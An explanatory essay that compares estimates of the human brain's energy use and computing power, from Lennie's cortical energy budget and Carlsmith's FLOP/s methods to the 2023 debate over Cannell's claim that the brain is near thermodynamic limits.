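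Lennie also worked from the top down, using brain scans of glucose use to calculate that the human cortex makes 3.4 × 10^21 ATP molecules a minute. About half of that powers the ion pumps, which use most of their share to maintain the resting voltage of neurons and support cells. What remains can support an average of only 0.16 spikes per second in each of the cortex's 19 billion neurons. If a strong signal means ten spikes in a fifth of a second, only one cortical neuron in 312 can be sending one at any moment, even if all the others are silent.

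The corrected sodium ratio barely changes this, raising the average to about 0.22 spikes a second. A bigger weakness is that Lennie subtracted one large, uncertain number from another. If maintaining the resting voltage took 10 percent less energy than he supposed, a third more would be left for spikes. When he chose every uncertain value to minimise the energy each spike needs, he got 0.94 spikes a second, which is still far too low for most of the cortex to be active at once.

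A different kind of estimate gives some support for the total. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) divided the energy use of primate cortex by its number of synapses and got 160,000 to 280,000 ATP per synapse per second. Lennie's figures for human cortex imply about 170,000. The same study found that energy per synapse stays almost constant as a mammal grows up, even as the number of synapses rises and falls.

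### Moving information and transforming it

All these budgets sort energy by the part of the cell that uses it. William Levy and Victoria Calvert instead sorted it by whether it is used for communication or computation. In *Brain power*, Balasubramanian (2021) explains that communication moves information without changing it, as the optic nerve does between the eye and the brain, while computation turns inputs into a new output. Levy and Calvert treat each neuron as estimating some hidden quantity from the signals it receives, and they count spikes and the release of transmitter as communication.

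The first version of Levy and Calvert's paper, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), estimated that communication uses over 20 times as much energy as computation. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, the revised version, gives 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for communication. They published the work in a journal in 2021, and people usually quote the revised ratio of 35. These figures are for energy supplied as ATP, whereas the familiar 20 watts is for the energy in the brain's glucose, some of which turns to heat while cells make ATP.

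Levy and Calvert's ratio of 35 depends heavily on what counts as computation. Howarth and colleagues attribute half of the cortex's signalling energy to receptors on the receiving neurons. If all of that counted as computation, the cortex would use more energy on computing than on communicating. Levy and Calvert use a narrower definition, which is defensible.

Computer chips have a similar imbalance. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that adding two 32-bit numbers on a chip may take 20 femtojoules (2 × 10^-14 joules), while fetching them from memory can take 65,000 times as much energy.

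### The energy cost of a neural bit

According to *Brain activity and cognition*, Simon Laughlin and colleagues published the first explicit figures for how much energy sensory information requires in 1998. In the blowfly's visual system, sending one bit across a chemical synapse took about 10,000 ATP molecules, or 8 × 10^-16 joules. Sending it as spikes or as a smoothly varying voltage took 1 million to 10 million ATP molecules.

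Noise helps to explain why a bit takes more energy in some places than in others. In a standard formula from information theory, a noisy signal carries ½ log2(1 + S) bits, where S is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. A neuron can raise S by opening more channels or releasing more vesicles, and S then grows roughly in proportion to the energy used. An S of 3 gives one bit and an S of 255 gives four. The clearer signal carries four times as much information but uses 85 times the energy, or about 21 times as much per bit. Many weak, noisy signals can therefore carry the same information with less energy than a few precise ones.

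The blowfly's 10,000 ATP per bit is probably too low for the human cortex. By Lennie's figures, a successful transmitter release in the cortex uses about 160,000 ATP, so it would have to carry 16 bits to match the fly. That seems far too many for an event that is little more than a yes or a no.

Storing a bit takes more energy than sending one. *Information Thermodynamics* estimates that a synapse uses about 5 million kT, or roughly 250,000 ATP molecules, to store one bit through learning. But the chemical changes behind learning use only 4 to 11 percent as much energy as synaptic transmission, presumably because synapses transmit far more bits than they store.

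### What mental effort adds

Demanding tasks add only about 5 percent to the brain's energy use. According to *The restless brain*, Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues first observed that mental tasks barely change the total more than 50 years before that paper.

Energy use in a single region can change much more than in the whole brain. Lennie cites scans in which the visual cortex used about 50 percent more glucose when people looked at a rich flickering pattern than when they were in darkness or had their eyes closed. A large rise in one region adds little to the brain's total if energy use elsewhere stays about the same.

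Nobody knows exactly where the resting energy goes. Quanta Magazine reports that maintaining the voltages across membranes takes at least half of the brain's energy. *The restless brain* mentions estimates that 60 to 80 percent supports signalling set off by spikes, though it advises caution about how researchers reached them. Lennie estimated that the ion movements caused by spikes use 13 percent of the cortex's energy. These numbers can't all be right. They disagree partly because nobody has a good estimate of the average firing rate of human neurons.

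The brain at rest uses about 95 percent of the power it uses during demanding mental work. It is still regulating the body, going through memories and plans, and, in one neuroscientist's view, constantly predicting what will happen next. Using that much power would seem wasteful in an idle computer, but we don't know whether the brain's resting activity is worth the energy. The small increase in power during mental effort is therefore weak evidence for or against the brain's efficiency.

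### Signs of economy

There is much better evidence of economy in how neurons signal. Quanta Magazine describes calculations that a neuron would send the most information at about 250 spikes a second, whereas real neurons average about 4. The rate that sends the most information per ATP is below 10 spikes a second. A neuron uses energy to maintain its resting voltage whether it fires or not, so a silent one wastes that energy, while a very busy one uses energy on many spikes that add little information. Lennie's estimate of the average rate in human cortex is even lower than 4.

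Synapses also often fail to transmit signals. On average, an arriving spike causes a synapse to release neurotransmitter only about 20 percent of the time. A neuron receives thousands of inputs and fires rarely, so its output can't carry all the information that reaches it, and losing some inputs may save energy while doing little harm. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* tested this idea in a simulated network that learned to recognise objects in pictures. Random failures gave the network more useful information per unit of energy.

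Evolution has also economised on the brain's wiring, up to a point. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* reports that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but speeds up its signals by only about 40 percent. Larger brains save space and energy by grouping neurons with similar jobs together and keeping long connections few, but they don't cut wiring to the minimum. The article describes studies in which people with more direct connections between brain regions tended to have higher IQs or better working memory. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, likewise conclude that the human brain favours complex behaviour even though this requires relatively high energy use.

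Some axons are almost as thin as they can be. Heat makes the channels in an axon's membrane open and close at random. In a very thin axon, the current from one stray opening changes the voltage much more than it would in a thick one, and can set off a false spike. Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, modelled this effect channel by channel, using data from rodents and squid. False spikes became exponentially more common as the axons got thinner, and below 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres they obscured the real signals.

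Noise degrades signals even above that limit. In a squid-type axon 0.2 micrometres wide, the timing of each spike became less precise as it travelled, reducing the information it carried from about 3.5 bits to 2.6 bits over the first two millimetres. Raising or lowering the main properties of the membrane and its channels by 50% didn't remove the problem.

Real axons come close to the simulated limit. Some of those that carry pain signals are only 0.1 to 0.2 micrometres wide. The local axon branches of cortical neurons average 0.3 micrometres, so they could in principle be about a third as wide before communication failed. The limit comes from simulations, but its match with anatomy across species is unlikely to be a coincidence.

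The most direct evidence of a trade-off between energy and quality comes from mice on restricted diets. In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) kept male mice at 85 percent of their normal weight for two to three weeks. They let the mice eat their fill before each recording, to separate the effects of long-term scarcity from those of immediate hunger. They measured currents in the visual cortex while the mice watched films of natural scenes.

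In underfed mice, the currents entering through excitatory synapses were 29 percent smaller than in well-fed mice, and reversing them took 29 percent less ATP. Each receptor channel let through less current, but the neurons fired just as often because they had become more sensitive, with a resting voltage closer to the threshold for a spike.

This saved energy but made the neurons noisier. Small random fluctuations set off spikes more easily. Neurons that normally respond to lines at one angle responded to a 32 percent broader range of angles, and the mice were worse at telling similar patterns apart. Giving them leptin, a hormone that fat cells produce, restored precision.

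The effect may be largely confined to males. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2024), in *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, repeated the experiment with female mice and found that energy use fell by 12 percent, compared with 24 percent in males by the same imaging method. The drop in females was not statistically significant, although the study couldn't rule out a small effect. The females' leptin hadn't fallen significantly either. So the male result shows that a mammal's cortex can save energy by giving up precision, but this isn't a general rule for hungry animals.

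### Economical compared with what?

Together these findings make a good case that evolution has economised. We would expect this, because the brain is 2 percent of the body's weight and uses 20 percent of its energy, and food was scarce for most of our ancestors. But the findings are evidence only of a local optimum, meaning a design that small changes would make worse. A very different design could still be far better.

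During a spike, cortical neurons let in only 24 percent more sodium than the minimum needed to change the voltage of a fatty membrane surrounded by salt water. A machine that signalled with light, or with electrons in a wire, would have a different minimum. The limit on axon width similarly follows from the noisiness of protein channels. A stiffer channel would be less noisy but would take more energy to switch. Evolution reached a good compromise for channels of this kind, but we can infer little from that about devices that don't use them.

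Natural selection also has trouble reaching designs very different from existing ones. Each generation needs a working brain to survive, so evolution can't scrap the neuron and start again, as engineers can when they switch technologies. And because selection favours survival and reproduction, it saves energy only when the saving helps them more than the accompanying loss harms them.

*The Limits of Intelligence* includes a counterargument from the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth, who says that the brains of honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals look very different but share the same basic circuit arrangement for tasks such as vision and navigation. When separate lineages arrive at the same solution, there may be little room left to improve it. This is a reasonable argument about how best to arrange neurons, but all these animals inherited neurons from the same distant ancestors, so the similarity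 doesn't show whether neurons are the best components. Laughlin doubts that brains face a hard limit and expects "a law of diminishing returns".

*Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, the 2026 paper mentioned earlier for its neuron count, goes much further. It estimates that the brain's computing and communication use only 1.26 times the Landauer limit, and attributes this to long evolution. The paper describes its figure for the limit, 2.37 watts, as a rough reference. For that figure to be right, the brain would have to erase about 8 × 10^20 bits a second, or 9 billion for every neuron. Levy and Calvert's first version estimated an information rate of a little over 7 bits per neuron per second. A neuron may well erase more bits than it sends, but the 1.26 estimate isn't credible without a good explanation for a billionfold difference.

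Levy and Calvert's results show that neurons can use energy economically and still be far from a physical limit. They calculated how many synaptic transmissions it should take to make a neuron fire if evolution had maximised the information computed per joule. Two methods gave 2,500 and 2,000, close enough to suggest that real neurons are near that optimum. Yet they found that a neuron's computation uses about 100 million times more energy per bit than an ideal device would.

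## How much computing does the brain do?

Any figure for the brain's efficiency requires an estimate of how much computing it does as well as how much energy it uses. Levy and Calvert, for example, had to estimate how many bits a neuron handles before they could calculate how much energy its computation uses per bit. Estimates of the whole brain's computing range from 10^12 to more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

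A computer's makers can state its FLOP/s because they decided what counts as an operation and built circuits to perform it. Nobody designed the brain this way, and we don't know which of its events to count, such as ion channels opening, vesicles releasing transmitter or neurons firing. The instruments for measuring brain activity are also poor. Carlsmith explains that neuroscientists can record only a limited number of neurons at once and can't record all the synapses of even one neuron at the same time.

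Better instruments might not be enough. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, in which they could observe and change anything. They found interesting patterns but couldn't tell from them how the chip processes information. Biologists have had a map of the connections among the 302 neurons of a small worm, *C. elegans*, since 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations.

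Carlsmith therefore asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, given the right software. He compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. An engineer may work out that 100,000 bricks are enough to replace the steel, but not whether 50,000 would do. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods.

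| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional | Retina, as a detector of edges and motion | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional | Retina, as modelled by neural networks | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional | Visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | Energy use and the Landauer limit | at most 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
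| Communication | Comparison with one chip | at most 10^14 |
| Communication | Comparison with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which estimates how much arithmetic it would take to reproduce the brain's internal signals. He reasons that a process inside a cell affects what the brain can do only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model can leave out any process that doesn't.

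1. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
2. Each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spike a second. Many older estimates assumed 10 or even 100, which Lennie's energy budget makes hard to believe. Multiplying by the number of synapses gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic operations a second.
3. Each synaptic operation takes 1 to 100 FLOPs to reproduce. One is enough if all that matters is adding the synaptic weight to the next neuron's voltage. A hundred leaves room for complications, such as the way the current through a synapse rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds.

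The result is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 10^15 with values near the middle of each range (3 × 10^14 synapses, 0.3 spikes a second and 10 FLOPs). We can partly check the first two steps with Lennie's figures. If each of the cortex's 19 billion neurons fires 0.16 times a second and each spike reaches 17,500 synapses, the cortex alone performs about 5 × 10^13 synaptic operations a second.

A model must also calculate when each neuron fires. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but models typically update each neuron at least a thousand times a second, while a synapse receives one spike a second or less. A simple model that adds up a neuron's inputs until they reach a threshold needs 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or roughly 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks ion currents, needs about 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith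 expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that much detail unnecessary.

Learning adds an uncertain amount of computation. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial neural networks, roughly doubles the arithmetic, because each forward pass through the network requires a similar backward pass. Three of Carlsmith's experts favoured an increase of about this size for the brain. Some more elaborate models of synapses might multiply the arithmetic by as much as 30.

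Someone using this method could easily count operations at the wrong level, as Carlsmith shows by applying it to a chip. The V100, a graphics processor made by Nvidia, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles a second. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip delivers about 10^14, so someone who didn't understand it would overestimate its computing power by a factor of about 200,000.

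Recordings suggest that about ten variables can describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons, so modelling every cell may be unnecessary. But a simulation that had to update every synapse every millisecond would need at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more convincing than those for higher ones.

### Scaling up from vision

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, at least roughly. The roboticist Hans Moravec chose the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which sends its output along about a million fibres. In his experience with robot vision, detecting an edge or a movement took about 100 calculations. Doing this ten times a second for each fibre takes 10^9 calculations a second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than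 the retina, depending on whether we compare mass, volume, energy use, neurons or synapses. Scaling up gives an estimate of 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second for the whole brain.

The retina does much more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and signaling that an expected flash of light hasn't come. Recent neural networks that predict the retina's spikes would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s to cover the whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina. These networks may do far more arithmetic than predicting the spikes requires, and they still don't reproduce everything the retina does.

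Carlsmith also made an estimate based on the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts pictures into categories, uses about 10^9 FLOPs per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. For his middle estimate, he multiplied this by 100 because people still recognised objects more reliably than such programs. He also assumed that the task uses 1 percent of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

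He admits that he largely made up the last two inputs. The second may not even make sense, and he likens it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. These estimates are weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't far too low.

### A ceiling from heat

Carlsmith's third method uses the Landauer limit to set a ceiling. The brain uses about 20 joules a second, and erasing a bit at body temperature releases at least 2.97 × 10^-21 joules. So even if the brain spent all its energy on perfectly efficient erasure, it could erase only about 6.7 × 10^21 bits a second. Housekeeping takes some of that energy, which lowers the ceiling slightly.

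If the brain did ordinary computer arithmetic, we could convert the limit on bit erasures into a limit on FLOP/s. Adding two 8-bit numbers turns 16 bits of input into 8 bits of output, so it erases at least 8 bits, and the limit is a little under 10^21 FLOP/s. Real multiplier circuits also discard their intermediate results. An efficient one erases about 512 bits for each 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the limit to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

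But the brain may not do anything like ordinary arithmetic, and a reversible process can in principle compute a great deal while erasing almost nothing. The limit on erasures therefore caps the FLOP/s needed to match the brain only if we assume that one FLOP is enough to replace whatever the brain does for each bit it erases. Carlsmith asked several physicists about the whole argument.

Wolpert told Open Philanthropy that the calculation was legitimate as a first rough upper bound on bit erasures, though he expected the true number to be far lower. A rigorous version would need a large research project, partly because the limit applies to drops in entropy, whereas the brain's total entropy hardly changes as it takes in new information and does many things at once. Wolpert thought that anyone who believes matching the brain takes much more than 10^22 FLOP/s would have to answer the argument.

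Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, was "very convinced" by the ceiling on erasures, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020). He also accepted the step to FLOP/s, provided that a digital computer can simulate the brain's computation without much extra work, and he would find it fairly shocking if it couldn't. He argued that brains must discard a lot of information. For example, when a rock flies towards someone's head, trillions of photons carry information about it to the eye, and the brain has to reduce that information to a choice between dodging left and dodging right.

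Wolpert and Riedel disagreed about whether reversible computing can get around the ceiling. Wolpert said that a reversible computer must erase everything it has stored before anyone can reuse its memory, which cancels the savings. Riedel replied that most interesting calculations use far more memory for intermediate results than for their inputs and outputs. Bennett's method supports Riedel, because the machine undoes its intermediate work instead of erasing it. But neither thought the brain was nearly efficient enough for this to matter.

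In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2020), Kaplan, then a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, called the ceiling reasonable but very loose. He compared it to using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in an American presidential election. He still thought it was a useful answer to people who say we have no idea how much the brain computes. He doubted that vast amounts of computation happen inside neurons, because neurons are similar across species and it seems implausible that very simple animals would need it.

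Not everyone agreed. Michael Frank, the reversible computing researcher, thought it possible that some nearly reversible processes play a part in the brain's computation.

The best evidence against this is how much energy the brain's known parts use. The brain can use at most about 2 × 10^20 molecules of ATP a second. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do anything as useful as a FLOP. If he is right, 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain. This argument depends on judging how much useful work a cell could get from a molecule of ATP. As Carlsmith points out, it barely depends on the Landauer limit.

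### Comparing communication

The fourth method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. Christiano estimated that the brain can send about 10^11 bytes a second over short distances and 10^9 over long ones. A V100 chip moves data to and from its memory at 10 times the brain's short-distance rate, and to other chips at 300 times the brain's long-distance rate. If the ratio of computing to communication is the same in the brain as in the V100, the brain does no more than the chip's 10^14 FLOP/s.

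Comparing memory instead changes the answer by a factor of thousands. If each synapse stores about one byte, matching the brain's memory takes 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform at least 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

AI Impacts, a research group, estimated the brain's computing from its communication, using a standard test of how fast a computer can follow links through a large network. Eight leading supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each link they could follow per second. AI Impacts counted each synaptic operation as following one link, which gave 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith didn't check these communication estimates closely and puts little weight on them.

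### Carlsmith's conclusion

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a shorter account of the work, Carlsmith concludes that, more likely than not, 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. He gives less than a 10 percent chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He stresses that these are loose personal judgements and that experts have no consensus.

The full report gives more detailed odds for a model with a separate unit for every neuron and synapse. Carlsmith gives about a 15 percent chance that such a model needs less than 10^13 FLOP/s, 30 percent that it needs 10^13 to 10^15, and 30 percent that it needs 10^15 to 10^17, which leaves about 25 percent for anything higher.

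### Is a synaptic operation a FLOP?

Any direct comparison between synaptic operations and FLOPs is open to the objection that they count different things. A computer's FLOP/s rating measures how much arithmetic a user can have it do. If the rating is a million, the user can supply any million pairs of numbers each second and get back their sums or products. A synaptic operation is an event inside the brain's machinery, and nobody can give a synapse two numbers and get back the answer. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes a huge number of synaptic operations and produces the result of one FLOP.

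Comparing 10^14 synaptic operations per second with 10^14 FLOP/s therefore compares the brain's internal events with the computer's finished results. Counting internal events in both would give the V100 up to 2 × 10^19 transistor operations per second, while counting finished multiplications in both would give the brain far less than one per second. Neither comparison measures how well the brain or the computer could do the other's job.

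We can estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do what the brain does without assuming that synapses do arithmetic. Similarly, an engineer can work out how many bricks would hold up the same road as a steel beam, even though no particular number of bricks is equivalent to the beam.

The computing power needed to replace a brain depends on what counts as a replacement. It could be a close copy of the brain, the first system that engineers manage to build, or the most efficient program possible. Carlsmith considered several definitions and found none fully satisfactory. One promising idea is to imagine a perfect programmer and ask how many FLOP/s a replacement would need to perform the most demanding useful task that the programmer could make the original machine do. For a V100 GPU, this correctly gives 10^14. To apply it to a brain, we would first have to decide which changes count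 as programming the brain and which count as rebuilding it.

Most estimates near 10^15 operations per second assume that a computer would imitate the brain fairly closely, more or less synapse by synapse. An efficiency figure based on them is the number of operations per joule that such a computer would need to match the brain's energy use. If a better program could do the same tasks with a thousandth of the operations, an efficiency figure based on that program would be a thousand times lower.

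### Dendrites and higher estimates

Dendrites can combine their inputs in more complicated ways than in the simplest models, which treat them as wires that carry signals to the cell body. They can also produce spikes of their own, and one set of recordings in live animals found that dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies.

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that the branching shape of dendrites limits how much computing they can add. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs at one FLOP each and then applies a more complicated function to the sum at ten FLOPs, it uses 1,010 FLOPs. If ten branches each process 100 inputs in this way before the cell body combines their results, the count rises to 1,120. Even with one branch for every input, the count would rise only about elevenfold.

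However, this argument assumes that the model already uses a FLOP on every input at every time step, whereas Carlsmith's estimate counts only the inputs that receive a spike. If each branch needs updating every millisecond whether or not a spike arrives, a hundred branches could increase his estimate by a factor of 100 or more.

The highest estimate with experimental support comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues, who in 2020 trained artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. To predict the neuron's output accurately to the millisecond, they needed a seven-layer network, which uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, that comes to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. When they removed the effect of NMDA receptors, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough.

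This is evidence that real neurons are more complicated than the simplest models, but it isn't good evidence that the brain needs 10^21 FLOP/s. Beniaguev and colleagues thought that a smaller network might be enough, and the brain may not depend on such precise timing. Predicting a system can also take far more computing than the system itself performs. A supercomputer can struggle to predict a hurricane, even though a hurricane would be useless as a computer. If each neuron really performed as much computation as the seven-layer network, the brain would get about ten FLOPs from every ATP molecule, a hundred times more than Christiano thought possible. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested a good test: try to teach a single living neuron a task that such a network can learn, like recognising handwritten digits.

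*Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (Georgiev, Kolev and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar number by a different route. It proposes that the brain's basic operation is the movement of a single proton inside the voltage sensor of an ion channel, and that the human cortex performs over 1.2 × 10^21 of these operations a second. In the paper's energy budget, the cortex has about 3.7 watts left after maintaining the resting voltages of its cells, and dividing that by the Landauer limit gives 1.2 × 10^21 operations a second. The figure is therefore the maximum that the limit method gives for the cortex, and the cortex would reach it only by computing with perfect efficiency. Many channels must also open to produce one spike, so most of these proton movements can't be separate useful steps in a calculation.

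Neither result changes the range much. Carlsmith had already considered Beniaguev's work when he put the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 percent, and Georgiev and colleagues' figure adds little to the ceiling he had calculated. More complicated dendrites could well raise the answer towards 10^17 or somewhat beyond. The best-supported range is still 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, so any estimate of the brain's efficiency based on it is uncertain by a factor of up to 10,000.

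## How far above the physical minimum does the brain run?

If the brain runs on 20 watts and performs 10^15 operations a second, which is near the middle of the best-supported range, it uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per operation. That is enough energy to erase about 7 million bits at the Landauer limit.

If an operation needed to erase only one bit, the brain would be using 7 million times the minimum energy. Most useful operations erase more (an 8-bit addition erases at least eight bits), so ten bits per operation is a reasonable round number, which lowers the ratio to about 700,000.

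Lennie's energy budget gives a similar answer from the bottom up. One successful transmission at a synapse in the cortex uses about 1.3 × 10^-14 joules, enough to erase 4 million bits at the physical minimum. If the transmission does useful work equivalent to ten erasures, it uses about 400,000 times the minimum. The agreement is partly luck, because the first calculation divides up all the brain's power and the second counts only the energy of the transmission.

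Yudkowsky's estimate of half a million falls between these two figures, so it is reasonable for a machine that erases about ten bits per operation at the Landauer limit. It is also very uncertain, because at ten erasures per operation the ratio is about 70 million if the brain performs 10^13 operations a second and about 7,000 if it performs 10^17. Leaving out the energy the brain spends on housekeeping would lower all these figures somewhat.

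### Hundreds of thousands of ions

Much of the argument over these numbers took place in 2023. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, offered money to anyone who examined Cannell's technical claims in depth. In the discussion, Yudkowsky asked how a synapse could be anywhere near the limit. By his count, each spike releases about 10,000 transmitter molecules, which the cells must recover, and lets in thousands of ions, which they must pump out again. All these steps are irreversible.

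Lennie's figures strengthen the objection. They imply that the receiving neuron must pump out about 410,000 sodium ions after each successful transmission. Removing one ion takes about 6.7 kT, enough to erase nearly ten bits.

The brain's energy use is not in doubt. Whether most of that energy is wasted depends on how much computation each synapse does, and Cannell thinks it does a great deal.

### The energy of a reliable bit

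Cannell's calculation in *Brain Efficiency* starts from 0.1 eV for an unreliable bit and 1 eV for a reliable one, rather than the Landauer limit of about 0.02 eV. Thermodynamics doesn't require a machine to lose that much energy, though 1 eV is a sensible figure for conventional hardware.

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil objected that Cannell had taken his formula from a passage where Frank temporarily assumes that the machine discards all of a bit's energy. Cannell answered that he had also relied on Landauer's original paper and on analyses by Zhirnov and Cavin, who studied how far engineers could shrink transistors.

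Even if we accept Cannell's figure and allow 1 eV for each of ten erasures, the minimum rises only about 54-fold, and the brain still runs some 12,000 times above it.

### The energy of a synapse

Most of the disagreement comes from Cannell's account of synapses, which treats a synaptic operation as roughly one analog multiplication. An analog device represents a number by a physical quantity, such as the number of ions that cross a membrane, whereas a digital device uses separate bits.

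Random variation limits the precision of an analog number. If N ions cross independently, the count typically varies by about √N, so the device can distinguish only about √N levels. Eight-bit precision means 256 levels, which requires about 256 × 256, or 65,000, ions. Cannell's formula, which also allows for ions that cross when they shouldn't, gives about 100,000.

These carriers use a little under 0.1 eV each, or about 6,000 eV (10^-15 joules) per multiplication. The brain would need at least 0.1 to 1 watt to perform 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic operations a second. Cannell points out that 100,000 is also about the number of ions that cross the receiving membrane in a typical transmission, and he takes the match as support for his argument.

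Erasing ten bits at the Landauer limit takes about 0.2 eV, so Cannell's minimum for a synapse is about 30,000 times higher. He also assumes the brain uses 10 watts, where others assume 20. Together, these choices are enough to explain the 50,000-fold difference between his estimate and Yudkowsky's.

DaemonicSigil replied that no law of physics requires a machine to multiply in this way. Two 8-bit numbers contain 16 bits in total, and erasing them takes at most 0.32 eV, nearly 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure. This would hold even if the brain made good use of the randomness in analog signals, because a machine can take random bits from the heat around it and, in principle, gain a little energy by doing so.

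The figure of 0.32 eV is a fair limit for all possible machines, but a multiplier could reach it only by undoing its intermediate results, which is called reversible computing. The ordinary multiplier circuit in Carlsmith's estimate erases about 512 bits per multiplication. Erasing them takes 9.5 eV at the Landauer limit, or 512 eV if the circuit loses 1 eV per bit, as Cannell expects of conventional hardware. Cannell also expects each switch to need about ten short segments of wire, each losing as much energy as the switch, which brings the total to over 5,000 eV.

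On Cannell's assumptions, digital and analog hardware need about the same energy for an 8-bit multiplication. His 6,000 eV estimate is sensible for a conventional device, but thermodynamics accounts for very little of it.

The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of eight bits, because each extra bit of precision takes four times as many carriers. Cannell chose eight partly because artificial neural networks seem to need five to eight bits per stored value to learn. But he cites measurements showing that synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, have an average precision of about five bits. A five-bit multiplication takes about a sixty-fourth as much energy as an eight-bit one. Cannell replies that a minority of very precise synapses would dominate the total. They would, but if only one synapse in ten reached eight bits, his minimum would still fall by nearly a factor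 of ten.

Cannell's better argument, made in the prize discussion, is that a synapse does much more than multiply. It also stores a weight, adjusts that weight as the brain learns, and amplifies the signal it passes on. He estimated that a digital circuit would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors to do all this, each using 1 eV per operation and ten times as much for its wiring, for a total of 100,000 to a million eV. By Lennie's figures, a real synaptic transmission uses about 80,000 eV, so a synapse may well be as efficient as any conventional digital circuit that could replace it.

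Yudkowsky replied that none of these jobs explained why the synapse had to move so many thousands of molecules and ions. Another participant objected that the brain may not need most of its synaptic operations, since engineers can often remove many parts of an artificial network without changing what it does. Cannell considered this a question about software, and said that people rate a graphics processor by the operations it can perform, even when its programs waste most of them.

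That is a fair way to rate hardware, but it means Cannell's minimum applies only to a machine that copies the brain's operations one by one.

### The energy of the wiring

Cannell's third source of energy use is communication. He treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, which is roughly the wavelength of an electron at these energies. To pass a bit along, each tile copies it from its neighbour and erases the bit it held before. At 0.1 to 1 eV per erased bit, a wire would lose that much energy per nanometre, or roughly 10 to 100 femtojoules per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules).

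The wires on real chips do use about that much, which is Cannell's main evidence for the model. He applies it to the brain using figures that imply about a billion metres of axons and dendrites carrying an average of 10 bits a second. This gives a minimum of about 1 watt, or 0.1 watts if the signals are less reliable. Adding the synapses brings the total to around one or two watts, compared with the 10 watts he thinks the brain uses.

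We can check parts of this against Lennie's budget, which includes 19 billion cortical neurons, each with about 11 centimetres of axon and dendrite. That makes about 2 billion metres of wiring, so Cannell's length is reasonable. With the corrected sodium ratio, a travelling spike uses about 1.3 eV per nanometre. If a spike carries about one bit, real axons use almost exactly as much energy as Cannell's model predicts.

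Cannell's total of 1 watt is harder to accept. With the same correction, Lennie's figures imply that the cortex uses only about 0.1 watts to carry spikes along its wiring, and the true minimum can't be higher than what the brain uses. The likely problem is the assumed 10 bits a second for each neuron, since a neuron that fires 0.22 times a second would have to fit about 45 bits into each spike. Cannell's figure is more plausible under energy budgets with higher firing rates.

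The critics mainly objected to the tiles themselves. DaemonicSigil pointed out that moving a bit need not take any energy, since a hard drive drifting through empty space carries its data any distance without using any.

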